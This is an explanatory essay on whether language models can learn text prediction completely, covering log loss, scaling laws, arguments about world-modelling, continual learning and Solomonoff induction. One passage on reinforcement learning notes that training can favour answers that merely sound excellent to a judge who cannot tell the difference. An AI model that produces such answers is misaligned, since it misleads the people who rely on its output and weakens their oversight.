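# Whether a hard prediction task can be learned completely, given enough data and scale

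## The question and the measures it is stated in

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to what the writers put next. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) showed that predictions of text, images, video and mathematics problems improve smoothly, following simple formulas, as the model and the computation used to train it grow. Models that predict better have generally also been better at answering questions, writing programs and working through mathematics. People therefore ask whether a model could learn the prediction task completely, given enough data and a large enough network, and what it could then do.

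The answers differ widely, partly because "learned completely" has several meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Some people hold that predicting human writing well enough would take general intelligence. Others point out that no predictor can foresee everything, or that a finite machine can learn only a limited amount from a finite amount of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, thinks both sides of the dispute over whether language models are "hitting a wall" are partly right. In this view, scale improves performance towards a ceiling that is close to perfect for arithmetic but well short of perfect for creative writing.

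### Next-token prediction and log loss

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text to measure how predictable English is. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when text is encoded as efficiently as possible. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) notes that, decades later, performance at Shannon's game essentially became the objective for training large language models.

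A modern model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the models that Scheibner and colleagues examined, tokens are four to five characters long on average. One of those models, OLMo 2 1B, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and assigns each one a probability at every position. The context is the stretch of earlier tokens that the model receives as input when it assigns these probabilities.

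To score a prediction, take the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, and then take minus its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one quarter costs 2 bits, one in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and a probability of zero for something that then happens costs an infinite amount. Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average of this score over the data. (Many papers use natural logarithms, and then the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

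The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole passage, so their logarithmic losses add up. The total is within a bit or two of the length to which a compression program could shrink the passage using the model's predictions, so the better a model predicts the passage, the shorter the compressed version can be.

### The part of the loss that no predictor can remove

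Six continuations are equally likely after the context "she rolled a fair die and got". A model that assigns each face a probability of one sixth has a loss of log2(6) = 2.585 bits whichever face comes up, and no model can have a lower average loss.

A model that gives "six" a probability of one half and each other face one tenth has a loss of 1 bit one time in six and log2(10) = 3.322 bits the other five times. Its average loss is 2.935 bits, which is 0.350 bits above the minimum, and further training could remove exactly that excess.

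When she does roll a six, the bad model has a loss of 1 bit and the better model has a loss of 2.585 bits, so a single outcome isn't enough to tell which model is better. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes a related point about real text, which is that without asking humans, nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on one word was unavoidable.

The general case takes two lines. Write X for the context, Y for the next token, p(y|X) for the true probability of token y and q(y|X) for the model's. The log loss is the average of −log q. Replacing −log q by −log p + log(p/q), which changes nothing, gives

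$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[-\sum_y p(y|X)\log p(y|X)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sum_y p(y|X)\log\frac{p(y|X)}{q(y|X)}\Big]$$

$$L(q) = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where E with the subscript X means the average over contexts. H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy of the next token. It contains no q, so it is the same for every model: this is the irreducible loss. The other term averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and this is the reducible loss. It cannot be negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that is at most log 1 = 0. It reaches zero only when q equals p. For the die it comes to (1/6)·log2(1/3) + (5/6)·log2(5/3) = 0.350 bits, as before.

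A perfect predictor is one with no reducible loss, though its log loss is usually well above zero. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes an omniscient algorithm that has all the information about the source of the data except how its chance events will turn out, and that still has a positive loss.

We know p for the die but not for real text, where we can measure only the sum of the two terms. The usual way to separate them is to fit a curve to the losses of many models and take the level at which it flattens as the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues, who call the rest the "reducible loss", state that this interpretation assumes an infinitely large transformer (the network design behind current language models) could match the data distribution exactly, given unlimited data and computation. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language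 Models* makes nearly the same assumption in a footnote. If transformers could in fact get no closer than a tenth of a bit above the true entropy, the fitted curve would flatten there, and we would count that gap as irreducible loss. The level at which the curve flattens is therefore not evidence that models can reach the true entropy.

### Four meanings of "learned completely"

The weakest meaning is completeness on average, meaning that the reducible loss, averaged over the training distribution, tends to zero as data and scale grow. Loss curves on real text are relevant here, with the caveat just given, as are theorems about whether a learner's predictions converge to the true ones. Henighan and colleagues seem to have come close on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels (192 colour values per image). Their billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of the fitted floor.

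A model can be well calibrated without having learned the task completely. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives 70% probability come next 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. This model is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. They show that for a calibrated model the reducible loss equals I(Y; X | q), the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the model's prediction q.

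Completeness everywhere is a stricter standard than a near-zero average loss, because it requires the right probabilities in every context, including rare ones. Suppose that in some context the next token is certain, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The error there is about 20 bits. If the context occurs once in a billion positions, it adds 0.00000002 bits to the average, which is too little to see on a loss curve. An average reducible loss of exactly zero would rule out such errors, because no context can contribute a negative amount to offset them, but every real model's reducible loss is above zero.

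Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much language models of similar size disagree, including training runs that differ only in their random seed. Disagreement shrank as a power of model size. In one model family that they broke down by difficulty, it shrank more slowly on the harder tokens, meaning those about which a fixed reference model was most uncertain. This evidence is indirect, because hard tokens are not necessarily rare and two models can agree and both be wrong. Artificial tasks give a cleaner test, because the researcher who designed the data source knows p and can compute the error in each context.

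A different requirement is that the model recover the source, meaning the process that produced the data. A model can match the probabilities without doing this. For example, a model that assigns one sixth to each face of a die matches the die's probabilities exactly but contains nothing about how the die tumbles. A full simulation of the throw, lacking only the starting spin, would give the same six probabilities.

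Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on real web pages and found that three of them agreed almost perfectly once the context was longer than 1,000 characters, while the models differed noticeably at contexts under 100 characters. They conclude that a model can compress long texts well, and so reach a good average loss, while missing some of the short-range structure expected from rules of spelling and grammar. A predictor with no reducible loss at any context length could not have missed that structure, so the finding is about incomplete learning and leaves open what a perfect predictor would contain. The best evidence again comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can look for the known process inside the network, or change the data and see whether the predictions change accordingly.

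Most people care about competence, meaning that the model can do whatever the task seems to require. Log loss is an imperfect measure of this. A model could write flawless code with its log loss well above zero, because many programs meet the same specification, with different variable names and layouts. As Majumdar notes, the tokens of a program therefore keep some entropy even when a working program is fully achievable. Conversely, a model with the lowest achievable loss can still make mistakes. If a third of the writers in some corpus get a sum wrong, a perfect predictor of that corpus assigns a third of its probability to wrong answers.

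A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Henighan and colleagues further trained their image models to name the object in a picture. Larger models kept getting better at this even at sizes where the prediction loss had nearly stopped falling, and they suggest that much of an image's meaning may be in the last few bits of loss. In their mathematics experiments, though, performance on problems harder than those in training depended mostly on how well a model did on the training distribution, and larger size gave no benefit beyond that. Log loss on the training distribution therefore cannot establish how competent a model is. That requires tests of what models do and comparisons between models trained with different objectives.

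### Data, parameters, computation and context

A model can sit above the floor for several reasons, and they have different remedies. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper behind the widely used "Chinchilla" scaling law, separates them by writing the loss as

$$L(f^*) + \big[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\big] + \big[L(\bar f_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\big]$$

Here f* is the best possible predictor, f_N is the best transformer with N parameters, and the barred f is the model produced by one pass over D tokens of text. The first term is the irreducible loss. The second is the loss added because the network is too small, which even unlimited data would not reduce. The third is the loss added because the model trains on only a sample of text and goes through it once.

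That last term also depends on computation, because the barred model comes from a certain number of gradient steps (small corrections to the parameters) and is not the best fit to its D tokens. Too little computation can therefore look like too little data. Computation also matters when the model makes its prediction. If a text gives a large number followed by its prime factors, the context determines the factors and the irreducible loss on them is zero, but finding them may take far more arithmetic than the network does per token.

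The order of the limits also matters, because a network that grows without bound on a fixed text can memorise that text and predict new text badly. Henighan and colleagues let the data go to infinity first, then network size and computation, so they do not need regularisation (methods that limit memorising).

The Chinchilla law writes the three terms as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with constants fitted from experiments. Majumdar derives a variant that replaces the sum of the two shrinking terms with the larger one, so the scarcer resource determines the loss and adding more of the other barely reduces it. His derivation relies on strong assumptions about the statistics of the data and how networks learn them. In both versions, the loss approaches the floor E as N and D grow together.

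Unlike more data or parameters, a longer context can lower the irreducible loss itself. If an earlier sentence in the story says that the number on the die was even, three faces remain possible for a model whose context includes that sentence, and the irreducible loss is log2(3) = 1.585 bits. For a model whose context begins after that sentence, the irreducible loss is still 2.585 bits, assuming that other stories have odd numbers as often as even ones. The irreducible loss of a text is therefore defined only for a given amount of context.

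In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) therefore give each context length n its own floor on the loss, H_n, which can fall but never rise as n grows. Its limit is the entropy rate of the source, which *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) identifies as the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited context. In natural languages, H_n falls slowly. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that each further step of context lowers the conditional entropy by less than a bit. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters, although on poetry it seemed to level off. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge so slowly that the trends seen so far may not be the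 final ones.

Majumdar also distinguishes two kinds of missing context. The first exists and someone could supply it, such as a company's documents or a user's taste in prose. The second has no fixed value, as when the right ending for a story depends on who is reading. Supplying context lowers only the part of the floor due to the first kind, while more data and parameters affect neither part.

A longer context helps a model only if it has enough training data to use it. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, a model can use a token n places back only if the statistical link between tokens that far apart is stronger than the sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. More data therefore lets the model use a longer context, and most of the gain from extra data comes from this. They tested the theory on small models that could use a few tens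 of tokens of context, so we don't yet know whether it holds for the largest models.

With too little data, extra context can make predictions worse. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text at various context lengths. Each amount of data had a best context length, beyond which the loss on new text rose, and that length grew with the data. Beyond it, the reducible loss rose faster than the floor fell.

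## What a perfect predictor of text would have to know

People who expect text prediction to lead to general intelligence usually argue as follows. Writing contains evidence of what produced it, such as the facts the writer was reporting and the reasoning that connected them. A model can learn spelling and grammar without modelling these causes, but it must model them to lower its loss further. With more data and larger networks, the loss keeps falling until the model has learned them. A user can then elicit what the model has learned with a suitable prompt, the text the model receives as context. If this argument is right, a model that had learned the task completely would have at least the abilities of the people who wrote its training text, and perhaps far greater ones.

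Hardly anyone denies that writing bears traces of its causes. The other steps are more doubtful, and the argument needs all of them.

### The argument in its best-known versions

Gwern Branwen gave the most detailed version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Branwen follows a model as it learns to predict text one character at a time. With no knowledge, the model needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Below 3 bits, the model has learned which words tend to appear together, so "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely. Around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 it can write a few sentences that sound human.

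By this stage each remaining mistake adds very little to a model's loss. Branwen's example is a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that hasn't learned which pronoun goes with the name gives "he" and "she" equal probability and loses 1 bit, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. A model that forgets ten sentences later whether a character is alive loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen puts human prediction at about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. Branwen's slogan that "the last bits are deepest" reflects the view that this gap consists of everything the models still got wrong about cause and effect, people's intentions and where an essay is heading.

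DragonGod's *The Limit of Language Models* sets the argument out in premises. If X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. Language is a model of the world, since people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. GPT-3 models language, so GPT-3 models the world. DragonGod also points out that much text consists of material such as timestamps, log files, databases and records of experiments, rather than conversation or opinion. A model that predicted these perfectly would have to model whatever the instruments were measuring.

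DragonGod builds on a thesis by janus, another pseudonymous writer, that a system able to predict everyone is more capable than any person it predicts. The combined record, rather than the ability of the best single author, limits what such a system can learn. DragonGod therefore treats humanity's recorded knowledge as a lower bound on what a language model could learn in the limit, to which the model could add new inferences from that knowledge.

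### Text that is harder to predict than to write

A perfect predictor of human writing would have to be more capable than the people who wrote it, because some text is far harder to predict than to write. For example, someone can write a list of large numbers with their prime factors by choosing the factors first and multiplying them, but a predictor that sees each number before its factors has to factor it.

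A perfect predictor of text would even have to invert hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and for a good one, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text except by guessing. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the password it came from, and each password is 12 random letters and digits. The page's author only had to invent the passwords, compute their hashes and print each hash before its password. A model that cannot invert the function loses 12 × log2(62), or about 71 bits, on each password, while a perfect predictor loses practically nothing because the hash determines the password.

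The order in which the password and its hash are printed makes a large difference. If the password comes first, every predictor loses 71 bits on it, because nothing earlier on the page determines it, but a model that has learned to compute the hash function then predicts the hash with no further loss. If the 256-bit hash comes first, it looks random to a model with limited computation, which loses 256 bits on the hash and another 71 on the password, for a total of 327. The irreducible loss of the pair is 71 bits in both orders, but only a predictor with enormous computing power can reach it when the hash comes first.

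Scientific papers pose a similar problem to hashed passwords. A paper might describe a new compound, explain how the chemists made it, and then give its melting point, which they read off an instrument. To predict that number before it is published, a model has to work it out from the molecule's structure, which may be beyond any living chemist. Similarly, a model predicting a news report has to work out events that the reporter only had to watch and write down.

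Human error also makes text harder to predict. Predicting which wrong total someone will write for a column of numbers requires knowing the right total, the common mistakes and something about the person, even if the person made only one slip. Writers also have more time than the model. A novelist can spend a day on one page, or change the first chapter after finishing the last. The model has to produce its probabilities from left to right, with roughly the same computation for each token.

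So predicting text perfectly would take more than human ability, but a real model can predict well without it. Suppose an exam has a thousand ordinary questions and one famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Full marks would take a genius, but a student could score 99.9% without solving the famous problem, and nobody would infer genius from a score of 95%. Real language models are like the student who scores 95%, and they have many easier ways to improve their score than inverting hashes.

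The melting-point example also leaves unclear whether a perfect predictor must match the true probabilities or only predict as well as its training data allows. Every paper that properly reports a compound's melting point gives the same value, so the true probabilities favour that value whether or not anyone has measured it yet. A predictor that matches them favours it too, by definition. But if a learner's training data ends in 2010, even the best reasoner may be unable to derive from it the habits of a bacterium discovered in 2020. The best available prediction is then a spread of probability over the habits that such bacteria tend to have.

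### Whether low loss requires a model of causes

With unlimited data, a model could reach the lowest possible loss without understanding anything. For example, a program could only count how often each token follows each context of a fixed length. If every context recurs often enough, the counts converge on the true probabilities. The melting points would eventually appear in the training text, and the program would store them.

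Nobody could build that program for real text. With OLMo 2's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, there are about 10^100 possible contexts of 20 tokens, so almost any long passage is new. A model that predicts it well must use rules that carry over from other passages. Branwen applies this to addition. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method takes up. The network stores examples first because that is easier. But the web contains far more sums than that, and eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic.

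This argument is convincing for addition, where the rule is short and exact, but less so where a rough pattern provides most of the improvement in prediction. For example, a model can predict fairly well how characters in novels respond to bad news by learning what novelists usually write, without learning how grief works.

Text may also be consistent with more than one explanation of what caused the events it describes. Suppose thousands of people write that they felt better after starting to take a vitamin, and most of them began exercising in the same month without mentioning it. Their posts could be explained by the vitamin working or by the exercise alone. A model could predict every such post as well as possible and still have no basis for choosing between these explanations. Scientists test such explanations by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, but a model that learns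 from a fixed body of text cannot run that experiment.

DragonGod's premise that modelling is transitive has the same weakness. A copy of a portrait shows nothing about the sitter that the original painter left out. *The Limit of Language Models* concedes much of this. It concedes that people have probably never written down most of their tacit knowledge, meaning what they can do but have not put into words, and that the written record may fit other possible universes as well as ours. DragonGod still expects text prediction to reach superhuman general intelligence in the limit, arguing that people communicate most useful, purely intellectual work through language.

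Written text includes reports of randomised trials, so a model trained on it can learn causal knowledge from experiments that other people ran. It can also combine results that no single person has read together. But lowering the loss won't give the model the answer to a causal question if nobody has run the experiment and the existing results don't imply it.

### Where the loss might stop falling

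The loss could stop falling before the model becomes very intelligent, either because some predictions that require intelligence are too hard for any network of the current kind to learn, or because the model can reach the irreducible loss without being very intelligent.

Branwen takes seriously the danger that some predictions are too hard to learn, and admits that the argument never felt convincing before GPT-3. It seemed like a magic trick, or like a universal algorithm that can solve every problem but needs a computer larger than the universe. Logical reasoning might leave a signal in text so faint that learning it would take more text than exists. Networks might have to be impossibly large, or their architecture might be unsuited to abstraction. Or a model might train well but spend its capacity on more and more surface facts. Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence that things had turned out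 better than that. In 2020 it was good evidence that the loss could fall further, but it couldn't show how far.

A model can reach the irreducible loss without learning the skill behind a text if the text omits the information that skill relies on. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a rash by looking at it, but writes down only that the patient had a rash, followed by the diagnosis. The best prediction is then a list of diagnoses with their usual frequencies. A model that gives exactly those frequencies has no reducible loss on that token, even though it can't tell one rash from another. A fuller record would lower the irreducible loss, and a model would need more diagnostic skill to reach it. The amount of missing information varies by kind of text, from proofs and computer programs, which include nearly everything relevant, to records of manual work, which leave most of it out.

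The DeepMind paper on the Chinchilla model reported 0.667 bits per byte on a large collection of web pages in 2022. This is below Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits per character, yet the model was some way from writing everything a person can write. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Shannon's volunteers guessed letters in ordinary prose without punctuation, while web pages contain a good deal of standard wording. Even so, a model can evidently beat a human score on average while people remain better at the parts they care about.

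### How little a rare skill saves

Suppose a skill raises the probability that a model gives to the right token from 1/32 to nearly 1. That saves 5 bits. Suppose also that the training text calls for this skill at one token in a million. The average saving is

$$5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000005 \text{ bits per token}$$

Even a model whose loss is only one hundredth of a bit above the floor could lack 2,000 skills of this kind. When a user needed one of them, the model would pick the wrong token about 31 times out of 32.

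Nobody would notice the missing skill from the loss. Two models that differ in this skill will also differ in many small, unrelated ways. If those differences typically change the loss on a token by half a bit in either direction, then detecting an average gap of 0.000005 bits at two standard errors takes (2 × 0.5 / 0.000005)², or 40 billion, tokens of test text. A few dozen questions that test the skill directly would show which model lacks it.

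The model can learn the skill even though it has only a tiny effect on the average loss. In a training run of ten trillion tokens, the skill comes up ten million times, and each time the training procedure corrects the model for lacking it. But the skill has to compete with other patterns for the network's limited capacity. A habit of style that saves only a hundredth of a bit at one token in a hundred lowers the average by 0.0001 bits, twenty times as much as the skill does. If a network has room for only one of the two, it reaches a lower loss with the habit.

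Whether a model learns a rare skill therefore depends largely on whether that skill uses the same methods as common ones. If the reasoning in an unusual proof also helps a little with predicting every argument, recipe and set of instructions on the web, then training strongly favours learning it. Branwen expects flexible general methods to come from problems that are similar to each other but not too similar, and thinks that a model may only memorise the answers to the rarest ones. A low average loss is no evidence that a model has learned the skills that share no methods with others.

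It is also hard to predict which abilities a given fall in loss will bring. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power of computation, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that observations could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Branwen more or less agrees, and answers "I don't know" to the question of what a larger model would gain. Even the size of past gains is easy to get wrong. Branwen estimates that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter.

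### Getting the knowledge out with a prompt

Suppose a network contained enough biology to work out a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and a user gave it the opening "This page explains how to cure Alzheimer's disease." On today's web, that sentence introduces advertisements for supplements and news of promising results in mice. A perfect predictor would continue with one of those, because its task is to predict the page. Starting the prompt with "The year is 2050, and this is a medical textbook" would help little, since text with that opening now comes mostly from fiction and from people experimenting with prompts.

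For simple facts, the best prediction is usually the true answer, because most people who write down the capital of France get it right. As the model improves, its predictions diverge from the truth, because once it has learned what is true, it can lower its loss further by learning who believes what and which falsehoods appear on which sites. A half-trained model might add more reliably than the people in some forum, then get worse at it as it learns how often they make mistakes. Children similarly say "goed" for a while before they learn that English speakers say "went".

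Suppose a model would produce a correct new answer one time in a billion. To make that answer likely, the prompt has to supply about log2(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 bits of evidence that it is coming. A user who doesn't know the answer may be unable to supply this evidence. The user could instead generate a few billion answers and keep the correct one, but this requires a reliable way of recognising it.

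In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction could only match human performance. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply, which was to ask the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that to predict ordinary people well, a model has to learn what about them produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. It should then be able to work out how someone with a different combination of characteristics would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

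The reply has a problem whether or not the training text contains anything like the prompt. If the text contains passages about a person of extraordinary wisdom, ordinary writers wrote them, so a perfect predictor will produce what ordinary writers imagine a wise person would say. If the text contains nothing like the prompt, log loss barely constrains the predictor's answer.

A context that never occurs in the training distribution doesn't affect the average loss, so two models can have the same loss, even a perfect one, and give completely different answers in that context. The loss hardly constrains answers in very rare contexts either. Contexts that make up a fraction f of the distribution can have an average error as large as ε/f, where ε is the reducible loss. If ε is 0.01 bits per token and f is one in a billion, the limit is ten million bits per token, which allows any answer.

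How a model responds to such a prompt depends on how it generalises, meaning how it extends what it has learned to cases unlike those in training. This depends on the network, the training procedure and the rest of the data. Sutskever's claim is about generalisation, and a low loss can't establish it. Other results give it some support. A network that has learned to add will get sums right that nobody has written down, and under some conditions chess models have outplayed the people whose games they learned from. But the claim needs evidence of this kind for each case.

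Developers can also make the useful prompts common by training the model further on questions followed by good answers. The model then predicts what a careful answerer would write, rather than the text of a random web page, so it no longer produces advertisements for supplements. But it still predicts the kind of answer that people were able to write, and if a question has no known answer, a careful answerer would say so.

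In 2023, Sutskever told Patel that the approach of the time would go very far but was "quite likely" not the exact form that general intelligence would take. In a second interview with Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). They also spent about ten minutes on why humans generalise better than models do.

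### Whether a model can copy months of learning

A mathematician who spends six months on a problem develops concepts she didn't have at the start. A model that could predict what she would write in the sixth month from what she wrote in the first would have copied her learning as well as her knowledge. A perfect predictor would do this by definition, or at least give the right probabilities for what she might write. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a language model cannot. Her learning changes the connections in her brain, but the model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it has to reproduce the effect of those changes using only the temporary activity inside the network as it reads its context.

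Byrnes imagines training a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. Information moves through the network's layers in one direction, so the number of layers limits how many of these steps the model can take while producing one token. It starts the next token with the same parameters, so the textbooks are as unfamiliar as before.

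Commenters reply that the model can write notes. Once it works out that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors, it can write this down, and its early layers can use the finished explanation when they process the next token. The network also stores intermediate results for everything in its context, and one commenter thinks these could do much the same job as updated parameters. Byrnes answers that the textbook already contains such explanations, so notes only make the textbook longer. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that training them to do it may be very inefficient, but thinks continued scaling could plausibly make them capable of it.

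Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment, so he offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models do worse in large private codebases whose many interconnected parts appear nowhere on the internet. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the more modest view that current models use long contexts poorly and may improve. Byrnes is more persuasive on the narrower point that a fixed number of layers limits how much new understanding can go into any one token. His argument leaves open how far notes can get around that limit.

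Others expect a practical workaround. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory notes and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, although it reports that one recent model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia, because they lose what they learn in a conversation when it ends, and suggests that methods for updating the parameters may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes would not count such a success against his argument, because the learning would come from the added updating procedure and not from imitation. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, reports a growing sense that continual learning is one of the widest gaps between humans and AI.

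### Reinforcement learning and the limits of its judge

A model trained on random digits would learn nothing useful, however close its loss came to the minimum. A model trained on a library written by superhuman authors would presumably learn superhuman skills. No such library exists, but reinforcement learning offers a way to start producing one. The model generates many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The training distribution is then no longer a fixed record of what people wrote, so the objection that it contains no superhuman behaviour is much weaker.

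The judge is the new limit, because training can reinforce a better answer only if the judge scores it higher. This hardly matters for some problems, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, and a program can check every step of a formal proof. In such fields, a model trained with a judge of no special talent can become better than every human expert.

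Nobody has a check like that for a twenty-year economic plan. In the method Sutskever described to Patel in 2023, people's feedback trains a reward function, which scores the model's output automatically. If those people can't tell an excellent plan from one that merely sounds excellent, they will rate both equally, and more training won't correct this. The hope is that skills learned where checking is easy will carry over to questions like economic planning, or will help people build better judges. This again depends on generalisation, which a high score on the checkable problems doesn't guarantee.

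## Theorems for learners with unlimited computation

With unlimited computation, one prediction method would learn almost any source without prior information about what kind of source it is. Ray Solomonoff proposed the method in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. The theorem about this method is the most encouraging of those on learning a prediction task completely, and its proof takes only a few lines.

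### Solomonoff's mixture

The method averages the predictions of every source that a computer could simulate. A source ν here is a rule that gives a probability to each sequence of symbols, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule. The mixture ξ gives a sequence x the probability

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

A source with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. The method's probability for a given next symbol is the probability of the sequence with that symbol appended, divided by the probability of the sequence so far.

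Suppose a mixture contains two sources, a fair coin with weight 1/2 and a coin that always lands heads with weight 1/8. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin contributes 1/2 × 1/1,024 to the mixture and the other coin contributes 1/8, which is 256 times as much. The mixture now gives heads a probability of 99.8% on the next throw. Its total loss on the ten throws is just under 3 bits, and the total stays under 3 bits however long the run of heads continues.

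The limit of 3 bits comes from the weight of 1/8, and the same thing happens with every source. The mixture is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the true source, then

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total log loss on the sequence. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The mixture therefore loses at most K(μ) bits more than that predictor over the whole sequence, however long it is. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives the same bound on the expected excess in nats, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives it for alphabets with more than two symbols, so it applies to tokens.

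If the shortest program for a source is a billion bits long (125 megabytes), the mixture's total excess loss on that source is at most a billion bits, however much text it predicts. Over ten trillion tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token on average, and this limit falls as the text gets longer.

Nobody knows how long the shortest program for human writing is. It would need to contain every arbitrary fact that the source keeps repeating. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 30 million of them would take about a billion bits. The mixture loses those 33 bits the first time a number appears and almost nothing when it appears again. A counting argument that Hutter mentions shows that no predictor can do much better than the mixture on most sources, because a predictor must either have the information built in or get it from the data.

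The inequality also holds when μ is a rival predictor, whatever the text's real source. A language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, plus a little code. On any text, the mixture's total loss would exceed the model's by at most about that much, or 0.011 bits per token over ten trillion tokens. The mixture's loss could also be far lower than the model's.

The bound limits the sum of the errors but barely constrains where they occur. A source might produce English for a trillion tokens and then switch permanently to Finnish. Its program is only slightly longer than that of a source that stays in English, and the mixture could not predict the switch from the English text, however long it was. The mixture would predict the first Finnish words badly and then recover. Neither the theorem nor a low loss guarantees anything about prompts that the source would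 never produce.

Approximations to the mixture, such as networks trained to imitate it, are even less reliable in rare contexts than the mixture itself. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can be arbitrarily close to the mixture on average while its total error on some sources grows exponentially with the length of the source's program.

### Why no computer can run it

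Solomonoff's theorem assumes that some program could compute the true source's probabilities. Hutter considers this a mild assumption, since it allows for every physical theory that scientists now accept. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, finds it hard to evaluate, because nobody knows whether nature is computable. Without the assumption, the comparison with rival programs still limits the mixture's total loss, but not its loss on particular bits. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) describes sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet the mixture never becomes reliably confident about the repeats. Gains on the other bits can offset the losses on the repeats.

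The mixture is not computable. To evaluate it, a computer would have to run every program, and some programs run forever without printing another symbol. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can produce approximations that converge on the right prediction, but it cannot calculate how close any of them is.

In 1963, Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing its probabilities for the next bit and appending the less likely one. The predictor gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit per position forever. The sequence is still computable, because this procedure is a program for generating it, and a predictor containing that program would have no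 loss.

The same argument applies to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, the least likely token always has a probability of at most 1 in 100,278. Anyone with a copy of the model could spend an afternoon choosing that token at every step and produce a text on which the model loses at least 16.6 bits per token. The argument shows that no computable predictor works for all sources. It doesn't show that any natural source is too hard to predict, because the text would be gibberish that no ordinary writer would produce.

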